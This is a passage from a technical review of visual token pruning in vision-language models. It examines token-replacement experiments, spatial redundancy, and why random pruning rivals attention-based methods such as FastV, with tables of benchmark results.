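They then replaced selected visual tokens with a single vector, the average of all visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet images. They asked the model to describe the image, to answer yes or no when asked if the object was there, and to answer one of 100 hand-picked questions such as "What is on the bed?". Besides the object's tokens, they tried replacing high-norm tokens, random tokens, and the tokens that contributed most to a "yes" according to the model's gradients. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

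| Tokens replaced | Number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 13 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and a one-token border | 33 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and a two-token border | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| High-norm | 3 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Highest gradient | 60 | 59% | 49% | 71% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 60 | 7% | 0% | 1% |
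| Random | 250 | 24% | 0% | 17% |

Replacing the 33 tokens on and around the object, 6 percent of the total, did far more damage than replacing 250 random ones. Replacing the high-norm tokens did almost no damage, consistent with the other removal tests.

Neo and colleagues collected 4,318 images, but the LLaVA-1.5 results in the first two tests probably come from only about 40, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, seem to come from several hundred images and show the same pattern. With a one-token border, LLaVA-Phi lost 83, 86 and 96 percent of its correct answers in the three tests.

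In the first row, LLaVA-1.5 still mentioned two thirds of the objects after their tokens were removed. This seems to support copying, but a larger study suggests a simpler explanation.

### Naming and locating objects in three models

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) repeated the test on 2,248 objects with two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL3.5-8B. They asked each model to list the objects in the image and, separately, to give the coordinates of a box around one of them. They selected every token whose patch overlapped the object by at least one pixel, about 8 percent of LLaVA's tokens. The table shows accuracy, with the box score averaged over three levels of strictness.

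| Tokens replaced | Naming: LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL3.5 | Box: LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-13B | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Object's interior only | 55.3 | 65.5 | 81.9 | 31.7 | 43.7 | 72.4 |
| Object | 19.4 | 31.4 | 33.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 11.3 |
| Object and one-token border | 11.3 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Object and two-token border | 10.6 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
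| Highest gradient, 8% (InternVL 16%) | 44.0 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Random, 8% (InternVL 16%) | 56.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 35.1 | 45.3 | 70.5 |
| Random, 48% | 54.8 | 61.3 | 81.7 | 25.7 | 34.4 | 59.0 |
| High-norm | 59.5 | 65.0 | 83.4 | 35.1 | 46.5 | 72.6 |

Replacing the object's tokens, 8 percent of the total, lowered LLaVA-7B's naming accuracy by 39 points. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it by 1.5 points. This is strong evidence against the strong form of the mixing hypothesis. If tokens were interchangeable, replacing the object's tokens would lower accuracy no more than replacing any others.

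Removing only the tokens from the object's interior hardly affected the model's ability to name it, so the tokens along its edge are usually enough. This could explain why LLaVA-1.5 did so well in the first row of the earlier table. Neo and colleagues don't specify how much of a patch the object had to cover for its token to be removed, and a few edge patches left in place might have been enough to identify the object.

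The box test adds another argument against widespread copying. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied randomly chosen object tokens into the patches around the object, the predicted box grew to include those patches. The models evidently determine the object's extent from the tokens that carry its content. If the encoder had already put the same content into every token, the boxes should have covered the whole picture before any tokens were copied. The encoder could still spread the object's identity in a different form that the language model doesn't process as the object itself.

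The pattern also holds for video. *CircuitProbe* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaced tokens in four models from the LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision families. On open-ended questions, replacing an average of 354 object tokens reduced the number of correct answers by 39 to 83 percent, while replacing 900 random tokens reduced it by 10 to 15 percent.

### How far object information spreads

Widening the mask shows roughly how far information about the object spreads. In the tests by Schaumlöffel and colleagues, the first ring of tokens outside the object contained none of its pixels, apart from errors in the outlines. Replacing that ring as well lowered naming accuracy by a further 8 to 16 points, and replacing the second ring lowered it by only 1 to 3 more. So usable information about an object's identity seems to reach the neighbouring patch, but much less of it goes further.

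Even this may overstate the spread, because the ring of tokens around a fork often contains a plate, and removing the plate makes the fork harder to guess. Removing matched random tokens doesn't control for this, because most of them lie far from the object.

Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, measured the influence of objects on nearby background more directly in small and medium-sized DINOv2 encoders. They encoded the same patches in the full image and in a crop, and measured how much each token changed. They compared background patches at the same image position because objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph. In the encoders with registers, background close to an object changed 8 to 20 percent more than distant background. This excess disappeared beyond about 16 pixels from the object, little more than the width of one patch, and faded towards the last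 layer. In the encoders without registers, there was almost no excess. LLaVA's encoder has no registers either, though it is a CLIP model and may behave differently.

Even spread over such a short distance could help random pruning. If an object covers 13 of LLaVA's 576 tokens, a random selection of 64 includes at least one of those 13 in 79 percent of cases, and at least one of the 33 tokens on or next to the object in 98 percent. But border tokens can't fully replace the object's own, since naming accuracy fell steeply when only the object's tokens were removed and the whole border remained. The benefit must therefore be smaller than the rise from 79 to 98 percent suggests, but it doesn't require information to be copied across the whole image.

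### Where objects are, as opposed to what they are

Some information is less local than an object's identity. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, used photographs of two objects and asked where one (the target) was relative to the other (the reference). Options included left, right, in front and behind. They replaced the tokens of one object at a time. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

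| Tokens replaced | Box around target | Box around reference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 |
| Target and one-token border | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 |
| Reference and one-token border | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 |
| Random, 10% of tokens | 83.6 | 83.9 | 95.1 |

The model could no longer draw a box around the missing object, but it almost always identified which side the object was on. Replacing the border too had a larger effect on the relation, lowering the score by 6.4 points for the target, compared with 1.6 for the same number of random tokens. The LLaVA results add little evidence because, before any replacement, LLaVA-7B scored 24.8 percent on relations, about what guessing among four options would give, and LLaVA-13B scored 40.2 percent.

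The surviving tokens may have carried the layout of the scene, but the model had other clues. Only one object was missing at a time, and if the remaining object is on the right of the picture, the other is probably on the left. The block of identical average tokens also shows where the missing object was. Liu and colleagues found that preventing the text from attending to the object's positions in every layer harmed answers about relations much more than blocking random positions did. This fits the idea that the replaced tokens still marked the object's location, although they could also have picked up content from other tokens inside the language model.

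Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, provide better evidence that layout is spread over the background. They showed a vision-language model images of three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of another. A linear probe trained on the squares' tokens to predict first, second or third place also gave consistent predictions on background tokens, in strips that lined up with the squares. They then swapped the left and right squares' tokens with those from a second image, matched so that the colours stayed the same. Swapping these tokens alone did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the squares' background strips as well made it choose the square on the opposite side.

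So the model uses background tokens as well as object tokens to determine the objects' order. But a background token on the left may indicate "first" because it encodes its own position, which requires no information from any object. Cui and colleagues found that the encoder represents both absolute position and position relative to other items, and only relative position clearly involves mixing information between tokens.

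The removal tests count less against the weak form, because every token might encode "this is an office" even if not every token encodes "cup". None of the replacement tests included a question about the type of scene. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) does study scene type by comparing full scenes with objects shown alone, but it removes the background before encoding, so it doesn't test what the encoder copies between tokens.

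The weak form therefore still holds for scene type, but it can't explain how a model answers questions about small objects. For those questions, a random subset of tokens usually has to include one on the object or very close to it.

### Misleading replacements and lucky guesses

Accuracy can drop because the model lost information or because the replacement pushed it toward a wrong answer. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that relies on one component to choose between two labels. If the component's information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of one half, but if the component is given the other label's value, the classifier assigns all the probability to the wrong label. Replacing a token in the middle of a cup with an average token might similarly act as evidence that no cup is there, and override weak copies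 of the cup information in other tokens.

An average vector still contains information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing a value with its average removes what varies across the reference images and keeps what they share. When vectors point in different directions, their average is also shorter than their average length, so the replacement is probably unlike any real token.

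The average vector seems to do little harm in itself, since LLaVA-7B lost only 3 points of naming accuracy when the vector filled 48 percent of the positions in the random controls. But those replacements were scattered, while removing an object's tokens replaces a solid region in the shape of the object. None of these studies used a block of the same shape placed on the background as a control. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) makes a more natural replacement by encoding an image twice, once with the background blacked out, and swapping object or background tokens between the two versions, so every token comes from a real encoding.

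Accuracy depends on what replaces the object's tokens. When Zhang and colleagues put the word for the missing object in place of its tokens in one of their video models, accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 17 to 83 percent. A wrong word lowered accuracy. If the other tokens had strongly encoded the object's identity, they should have helped to offset the wrong word.

Guessing from context makes copying look more common than it is. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted objects out of their photographs, the models still listed the missing object in 27 to 45 percent of cases, and answered "yes" in 56 to 70 percent when asked if it was present. The researchers therefore kept only objects that the models identified in the original image but not in the painted-out one. The filter can't have matched the final naming test exactly, because the unmodified models named only 58 to 83 percent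 of the objects it let through. Some of the 11 to 21 percent accuracy that remained after removing the object's tokens and a two-token border around them may therefore be guesswork. On Pascal VOC, which has only 20 object classes to guess from, LLaVA-13B still named 55 percent of objects without their tokens, down from 83 percent.

A model may also answer wrongly even when its visual tokens contain the information it needs. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the object and its colour, material or shape could be decoded from the visual tokens inside LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It estimates that the necessary evidence was present in 84 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70 percent of Qwen's.

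They also trained a classifier to tell tokens inside an object's region from those outside it, based on how strongly they pointed to the object's name. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 for LLaVA and 0.81 for Qwen. The object's name is therefore much easier to decode from its own region, but the background may still contain traces of it. Those traces could explain the success of random pruning only if the language model can use them after the object's tokens are removed, and in the replacement tests it mostly could not.

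## Redundancy already present in the picture

If the language model usually needs a token on or near an object to name it, random pruning can work only if it keeps such a token most of the time. Spatial redundancy may be enough for that even if the encoder moves no information between tokens, because large objects cover many patches and neighbouring patches often look alike.

### How often random pruning misses an object

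The table uses the earlier sampling formula to compare an object that covers 30 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, about 5 percent of the picture, with one that covers only two tokens.

| Tokens kept | 30-token object: average kept | 30-token object: missed entirely | 2-token object: average kept | 2-token object: missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 7.5 | 0.014% (1 in 7,000) | 0.5 | 56% |
| 64 | 3.3 | 2.6% | 0.2 | 79% |

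One surviving token may not be enough, since a single patch of brown fur could belong to a dog or a bear. Two or fewer of the 30 survive in about a third of draws when 64 tokens are kept, and in less than 1 percent when 144 are kept. If redundancy explains why random pruning works, losses on large objects should be small at 144 tokens and somewhat larger at 64, while losses on anything that covers only a patch or two should be heavy at both counts.

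The same formula shows how well a random subset covers the picture as a whole. A random 144 tokens include a given patch or one of its eight neighbours 93 percent of the time, and a random 64 do so 66 percent of the time. If the search extends to two patches in every direction, the figures are 99.9 and 95 percent. (Patches at the edge of the picture have fewer neighbours and do slightly worse.)

The encoder also produces similar vectors for neighbouring patches. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divided the grid of patch tokens into 16 square blocks and compared the directions of the vectors. In the early layers, tokens from the same block were more alike than different blocks were, as one would expect from the picture alone. The difference shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by layer 23, which looks like an effect of mixing. But the measure exaggerates the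 change, because it compares single tokens within a block but block averages between blocks, and averaging removes much of what makes tokens different.

### Removing patches before the encoder

The best way to separate redundancy from mixing is to delete patches before the encoder processes them, so they can't pass information to the others. Let A_before(k) be the model's accuracy when only k random patches enter the encoder, and A_after(k) its accuracy when all patches enter but only k random tokens are kept afterwards. A_before(k) measures the model's accuracy from the remaining patches alone. The difference, A_after(k) − A_before(k), estimates how much accuracy improves with information copied from the deleted patches. If a question could be answered from either the copied information or the remaining patches alone, a correct answer counts toward A_before(k) and is left out of the difference.

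Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, ran an early version of the first half of this test on ImageNet classifiers. They divided each image into 196 patches and blacked out a random selection. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, still classified 70 percent of images correctly with half the patches blacked out. The larger DeiT-B classified 37 percent correctly when only a tenth of the patches remained.

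Black patches aren't quite the same as deleted ones, because the encoder still produces a token for each, and those tokens can interfere with the others. With half the patches black, ResNet-50, a convolutional network about the size of DeiT-S, scored 0.1 percent, no better than guessing. DeiT-S still identified most of the images, which shows that they contained enough information to do so. A low score on damaged images is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

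Masked training uses the same redundancy. A masked autoencoder typically hides three quarters of the patches, gives the encoder only the rest, and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. Yamada lists a linear-probe accuracy of 68.0 percent on whole ImageNet images for an encoder trained this way. Such training could hardly work if the visible patches contained no information about the hidden ones. Its success doesn't show that they contain all of the hidden information, since a model can fill in a missing patch of lawn with plausible grass but can't recover a street number that appears nowhere else.

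A model's success at predicting hidden tokens is weaker evidence of redundancy in the picture than success at predicting hidden pixels. *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model can do well on this kind of token objective by making all its visual tokens nearly identical. The hidden tokens are then easy to predict whatever the picture shows.

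Yamada's own encoders were also trained on partly hidden images. One test deletes all but a random 10 percent of the patches, leaving the encoder about 20 of 196, and applies the linear probe trained on whole images. Another test covers half of the image with a single block of its average colour.

| Training | Whole image | Random 10% of patches | Half covered by one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled teacher | 71.3% | 52.0% | 43.5% |
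| Ordinary teacher | 65.3% | 41.3% | 34.7% |

With 90 percent of the patches deleted at random, the encoders kept 73 and 63 percent of their accuracy. Covering half of the image with a single block lowered accuracy more. Spatial redundancy predicts this result, because scattered patches sample every large region while a block can hide a whole object. The comparison isn't exact, since covered patches still produce tokens and deleted ones don't.

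The shuffled-teacher encoder also allows a rough comparison between removing tokens before and after encoding. Its accuracy was about 70 percent when it processed the whole image and 16 random tokens were kept, and 52 percent when it received only about 20 patches. Encoding the deleted patches therefore added around 18 points, even with slightly fewer tokens kept. Yamada designed the shuffled teacher to spread image-level information across tokens, so this encoder should benefit from mixing more than most, yet most of its accuracy didn't depend on the deleted patches.

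The shuffled-teacher encoder's lead over the ordinary one can't come from copies of the deleted patches either, since those patches never entered the encoder. The lead may come from being better at inferring the class from whichever patches it receives. Training with 85 percent of patches hidden instead of 75 also made an encoder more robust to covered regions, but its individual tokens held hardly any more class information, so Yamada concludes that the robustness must have another source.

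### The missing comparison in vision-language models

No published test seems to delete the same random share of patches before and after a vision-language model's encoder and compare the answers, though several studies come close.

Lan and colleagues removed visual tokens after encoding and image content before encoding, but in different patterns. Deleting a random 75 percent of the visual tokens after the projector lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on POPE, the object-presence test, by only about 3 percent. (Wen and colleagues measured a larger loss, 6.5 points, for the same model and number of tokens.) Before encoding, Lan and colleagues blacked out the top half of each image, or the top half and the bottom-left quarter.

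| Benchmark | Whole image | Half black | Three quarters black | All black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| A-OKVQA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| MME | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Removing three quarters of the image before encoding lowered the POPE score by 18 points, several times the loss from removing three quarters of the tokens after encoding. The encoder's mixing of information across patches could explain the difference, but so could the pattern of removal. A large black area hides some objects completely, while a random subset of tokens rarely misses a large object.

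LLaVA's mistakes fit the second explanation. In a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown", it found 92 percent of the objects in the original images but only 61 percent when three quarters of the image was black. Its accuracy on absent objects barely changed, falling from 96 to 95 percent. The model was failing to report objects, many of which were probably under the black area, rather than becoming generally confused.

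Models can also guess a hidden object from its surroundings, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues found with painted-out objects. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the whole box around an object, LLaVA still said the object was present in 71 percent of cases on POPE, down from 97 percent. The model answered "no" to every question when the whole image was black, so it wasn't saying yes out of general habit. On MME the figure fell from 74 to 20 percent, so how much the surroundings help depends heavily on the questions.

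Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, blacked out random image patches before encoding in three LLaVA models. The models could still answer some questions about science diagrams with 50 to 70 percent of the patches missing, though the questions were multiple-choice and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that guessing may have helped. They also gave LLaVA-1.5 one group of neighbouring visual tokens at a time, selected after encoding. Accuracy varied with the group's position and was highest near the centre, so the tokens' place in the image still mattered after 23 rounds of mixing. They didn't test deleting random tokens after encoding at the same rates as the blacked-out patches.

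*HSCR* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came nearest to a matched design. It dropped 70 percent of either the patches before the encoder or the tokens after the projector in a medical model that uses CLIP. However, it did this to provoke wrong answers for use as training data, and it reported how well the retrained models performed on intact images but not how accurate the original model was on damaged ones.

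The test should be easy to run. *SpurLens* (2025) deletes the patches that cover a chosen object, along with their position information, before they enter the encoder of Qwen2-VL. It has to delete patches in whole groups of four because the model later merges each group. The same procedure would work for patches chosen at random.

### Why the gap overstates mixing

Even a perfectly matched comparison would have a confound. The language model receives k visual tokens in both cases, so any effect of short inputs on it is the same. But deleting patches before encoding also gives the encoder an incomplete image. CLIP was trained on whole images, so with only a few patches, its attention weights and output tokens may be unlike any that occurred in training. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from this mismatch rather than from missing copies.

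Masked training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Yamada's training hid 75 percent of the patches from the student encoders, but the test hid 90 percent, and the probe had learned only from whole images. The 18-point gap therefore probably overestimates what mixing contributed.

Retraining gives some idea of how large the mismatch can be. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared pruning inside the encoder with pruning at the projector, before and after training each model on 282,000 examples with the pruning switched on. The table shows results for two methods that delete tokens, SAINT in the encoder and DivPrune at the projector, as percentages of the original, unpruned model's score. A retrained model can therefore exceed 100. "General" covers general questions and reasoning.

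| Model | Kept | Tasks | Encoder, original | Projector, original | Encoder, retrained | Projector, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | General | 86.7 | 93.3 | 99.0 | 103.4 |
| | | Reading text | 39.6 | 81.0 | 70.8 | 89.3 |
| | 10% | General | 81.4 | 87.0 | 97.5 | 100.4 |
| | | Reading text | 25.6 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 79.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 20% | General | 90.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 99.4 |
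| | | Reading text | 46.4 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| | 10% | General | 82.5 | 87.6 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| | | Reading text | 29.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 | 69.9 |

Before retraining, pruning in the encoder scored only 3 to 7 points lower on general tasks than pruning at the projector. After retraining, the gap was 1 to 4 points. For these tasks, keeping every token in the encoder to the end seems to add little information that the surviving tokens lack.

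Reading text is different. The gap was 29 to 41 points before retraining, but retraining reduced it to about 18 points on Qwen2.5-VL and to 4 or 5 on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, so the original gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests that the encoder copies text into other patches. With two methods that merge tokens instead of deleting them, the order reversed on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 at 10 percent, where the version pruned in the encoder retained 62.7 percent of its reading score and the one pruned at the projector retained 55.0 percent. The remaining gap on Qwen2.5-VL may come from mixing over short distances, since an encoder often needs several adjacent patches to recognise a word.

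These results can't replace the missing test, because the methods choose tokens by similarity rather than at random and use different rules in the two places. Tokens deleted partway through the encoder may also have already passed on some content, which would make the gap too small. Retraining can also change how much mixing occurs, because an encoder trained with pruning may learn to copy useful content into the tokens that will survive.

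A model without a vision encoder would avoid the mismatch. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one, Gemma 4 12B Unified, in which a linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into the language model. Tokens deleted at the language model's input have not yet exchanged information, so any accuracy that remains after random pruning must come from redundancy in the image, context or guessing. No random-pruning results for this kind of model seem to be available yet.

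## Whether the importance scores are at fault

Random pruning can match a scored method if the score picks tokens badly or if picking them well brings little benefit. The brute-force search by Cho and colleagues found subsets that retained about ten points more accuracy than the best existing method, which counts against the second explanation. That leaves poor scoring as the possible explanation. The best-studied scores use attention inside the language model, as FastV does.

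### A preference for the bottom of the image

Most of these language models encode token positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. The visual tokens enter row by row from the top of the image, and the question follows them. The bottom rows are therefore closest to the last prompt token, whose attention FastV uses.

Wen and colleagues ran FastV on 8,910 POPE questions and found that tokens near the end of the sequence received much more attention and were kept far more often. In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) measured the same bias in a model that combines a SigLIP encoder with Llama 2. When FastV deleted 75 percent of the visual tokens after layer 3, the remaining tokens lay on average 80.7 percent of the way down the image. An unbiased choice would average 50 percent, and keeping only the bottom quarter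 would average 87.5 percent, so FastV came close to keeping only the bottom of the image. The bias was weaker when they pruned after layers 8, 16 or 24.

*Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted the curve μe^(σx) to the attention that LLaVA-1.5 gives each visual token. Here x runs from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last, so the last token receives e^σ times as much attention as the first. For FastV on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, σ was 0.91 for attention and 2.56 for how often each token survived pruning. The last token therefore received about 2.5 times as much attention as the first but survived about 13 times as often. SparseVLM and two other methods also amplified the difference.

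When importance scores differ little, a small bias in them has a large effect on the ranking. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Text-Visual Attention* that scores based on the last prompt token's attention do differ little. That token spreads its attention across patches much more evenly than [CLS] does in the vision encoder, even after a correction for position. About 20 percent of the patch tokens receive 80 percent of the attention that [CLS] gives to patches.

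They also kept the visual tokens from only one quarter of the sequence at a time. In the early layers, tokens from the centre of the image gave the highest average score over four benchmarks, although the last quarter received the most attention. The gap shrank after about layer 10. This result is unsurprising because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, but it shows that more attention doesn't mean more useful content.

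### Padding

LLaVA-1.5 pads non-square photographs to a square before encoding them. For a 4:3 photograph, the padding fills a quarter of the square, or 144 of the 576 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that padding tokens have abnormally large values in a few dimensions and act as attention sinks, so FastV keeps many of them.

Changing what fills the padding hardly helped. Over three benchmarks, FastV averaged 62.0 with the usual average colour, 62.0 with another constant and 62.2 with random values. Filling the padding with a mirror image of the photograph moved the sinks to the background of the picture and raised the average only to 62.3. Preventing FastV from keeping any padding raised the average to 64.2.

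Padding and position probably also explain why attention scores gain so little from avoiding the dead tokens that Fan and colleagues found. A score that avoids dead tokens but keeps tokens from the bottom rows and empty borders has no clear advantage over random selection.

### Spreading the choices out

Wen and colleagues built Window FastV to test whether uneven spread causes FastV's losses. This variant divides the grid of visual tokens into windows and keeps the same number of top-ranked tokens in each. They also tested Reverse FastV, which keeps the tokens that receive the least attention. The benchmark scores below are for 144 kept tokens.

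| Method | GQA | MMBench-CN | POPE | TextVQA | Retention, 144 kept | Retention, 64 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0 | 54.1 | 79.4 | 51.7 | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| FastV | 56.5 | 42.1 | 71.8 | 53.6 | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Window FastV | 59.2 | 51.0 | 80.3 | 50.8 | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Reverse FastV | 49.9 | 26.4 | 59.8 | 36.9 | 70.8% | 61.8% |

FastV trailed random pruning by 5.2 points at 144 tokens and by 10.9 points at 64. The windows recovered 3.4 and 9.0 of those points, respectively, so uneven spread seems to account for most of FastV's deficit. About half of the gain at 144 tokens comes from MMBench-CN, but GQA and POPE improved too.

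Window FastV still didn't beat random pruning. Once the windows forced the kept tokens to spread out, choosing the most-attended token among neighbours was on average no better than choosing one at random. TextVQA is a partial exception, because the windows made FastV worse there. FastV's most-attended tokens probably cover some of the written words, and forcing the selection to spread out loses them.

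Spreading helped less when the task was to draw a box around an object. With 78 percent of the tokens deleted, average accuracy on eight such tests fell from 57.8 percent to 18.8 for FastV, 20.2 for Window FastV and 23.2 for random pruning. (Wen and colleagues label these averages as shares of the unpruned accuracy, but they are plain means of the scores.) Every score is a multiple of 1/101, which suggests about a hundred examples per test, so the difference between FastV and Window FastV could easily be noise.

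### How much a corrected score gains

Another approach is to correct the score itself. Endo and colleagues calculated FastV's attention without RoPE and compared the result with a regular grid that keeps every second token in each direction. They also combined the two by adding a sparser grid to the tokens with the highest corrected scores. The table shows average scores on four box-drawing tests, four sets of open questions and four sets of closed questions, such as those about counting and object presence.

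| Tokens kept | Boxes, layer 3 | Open, layer 3 | Closed, layer 3 | Boxes, layer 8 | Open, layer 8 | Closed, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 5.9 | 54.8 | 64.0 | 23.3 | 59.8 | 64.6 |
| FastV without RoPE | 16.7 | 59.0 | 64.7 | 27.3 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Regular grid | 28.0 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 30.3 | 59.3 | 64.4 |
| Both combined | 27.2 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 66.0 |

After layer 3, the corrected score tied with the grid on questions and did much worse on boxes. After layer 8, it beat the grid on both kinds of question. The combination did best in all but one column, though it kept somewhat more tokens.

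Pruning later also does less harm in itself, so Endo and colleagues checked whether the score improves with depth. They recorded which tokens the corrected score chose at each depth, then reran the model with only those tokens from the start. On RefCOCO, one of the box tests, the model scored 29.8 percent with tokens chosen after layer 8 and 16.3 percent with those chosen after layer 3. The language model's attention does indicate which tokens matter, but only after several layers, when pruning saves less computation.

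Removing RoPE doesn't always help. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, FastV's average over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4. Zhang and colleagues instead gave all the visual tokens the same position. FastV-style pruning then improved on every benchmark they tested, but it still scored below random pruning on some, especially POPE. Zhao and colleagues argue that language models also learn to favour recent tokens during training, so part of the bias would remain without RoPE.

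Their method divides each token's attention by the fitted curve and sets the scores of padding tokens to zero. With 128 tokens kept, it raised FastV's average from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. On a subset of three benchmarks, correcting for position added 2.0 points, removing padding added 2.2, and doing both added 2.6. The two corrections overlap because a landscape photograph has padding below it, at the end of the sequence.

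Zhao and colleagues didn't test random pruning, but Wen and colleagues did on the same model. On six of the seven benchmarks that can be compared directly, the corrected FastV scores higher with 128 tokens than random pruning does with 144. It leads by 83.1 to 79.4 on POPE and by 58.0 to 51.7 on TextVQA, while the two are nearly tied on VizWiz. Random pruning therefore seems to match score-based pruning on LLaVA-1.5 largely because of correctable faults in the scores.

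Random pruning is at a slight disadvantage in this comparison because it also keeps padding tokens. On a 4:3 photograph, about 36 of 144 randomly chosen tokens are empty. A better baseline would choose randomly among the tokens that contain some of the picture, which might close part of the gap without using attention.

### The same method, different scores

Comparisons between papers are also rough because the same method can score very differently in each. When FastV keeps 128 tokens, it averages 52.9 across ten benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' results and 59.6 across the same ten in Zhao and colleagues' results, although the unpruned model averages 63.1 in both.

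One possible cause is how researchers count tokens. FastV processes every visual token in the first few layers, so some studies make it delete more tokens later to reach the same average per layer as other methods. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, FastV averages 64 tokens per layer by keeping only 2 percent of the visual tokens, about 12, after layer 3. DivPrune prunes at the input and keeps 64 throughout. This difference partly explains FastV's retention of 60.9 percent in that test.

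The 64-token results from Wen and colleagues should also be treated with some caution. Their FastV scores on GQA, TextVQA and VizWiz match those in Zhang and colleagues' paper to the decimal, which suggests that both took them from an earlier source. The TextVQA score is 47.8, but Zhao and colleagues measured 55.1 with 64 tokens kept after layer 2. FastV's 11-point deficit to random pruning at 64 tokens and the 9-point gain from windows may therefore both be too large. The 144-token results look more reliable, since FastV's scores on GQA, POPE and VizWiz are close to those Zhao and colleagues found with 128 tokens. A smaller deficit would make the LLaVA-1.5 results more consistent with those from the newer models that Peng and colleagues tested, where FastV and random pruning were mostly about equal.

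### Attention in the vision encoder

Scores from the vision encoder avoid the bias towards late tokens, because the encoder's attention runs in both directions and no question follows the image. Zhang and colleagues ranked patch tokens by the attention they receive from [CLS] and kept the top 64. This beat random pruning by only 5 percent on TextVQA and 1.5 percent on POPE. Replacing some of these tokens with others chosen to be dissimilar added a further 2.3 percent on TextVQA and 3.6 percent on POPE.

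Encoder attention has a separate fault as an importance score, because attention sinks grow with depth, as *CAR* (2026) reports. In one example image from the paper, the top 1 percent of patches received 4 percent of the encoder's attention at layer 10, 8 percent at layer 12 and 25 percent at layer 23. At layer 10, the most-attended patches followed the strokes of some letters, and the model could still read the word after pruning. By layer 23, the ranking had little to do with the image's content. Pruning methods usually take their scores from the second-to-last layer, where the sinks are severe.

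The usefulness of a score also depends on the picture. Baek and colleagues measured how widely [CLS] spreads its attention with the entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the share that goes to patch i. Raising e to this power gives the number of patches that would produce the same entropy if they shared the attention equally. They measured the variety of the tokens with the effective rank, which applies the same calculation to the singular values of the matrix of token vectors. The result is roughly the number of independent directions that the tokens occupy. If every token were a copy of one vector, it would be 1.

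The table compares pruning by attention and pruning for diversity, each keeping 64 tokens. All rows except ScienceQA and POPE are parts of MME, each scored out of 200.

| Test | Entropy | Equivalent patches | Effective rank | Attention-based | Diversity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | 4.39 | 81 | 49 | 100 | 80 |
| Calculation | 4.47 | 87 | 58 | 55 | 40 |
| Reading text | 4.61 | 100 | 78 | 140 | 130 |
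| ScienceQA | 4.45 | 86 | 74 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Counting | 4.82 | 124 | 102 | 120 | 140 |
| Scene | 4.86 | 129 | 103 | 157 | 168 |
| Position | 4.90 | 134 | 109 | 105 | 111 |
| POPE | 4.87 | 130 | 106 | 77.4 | 86.0 |

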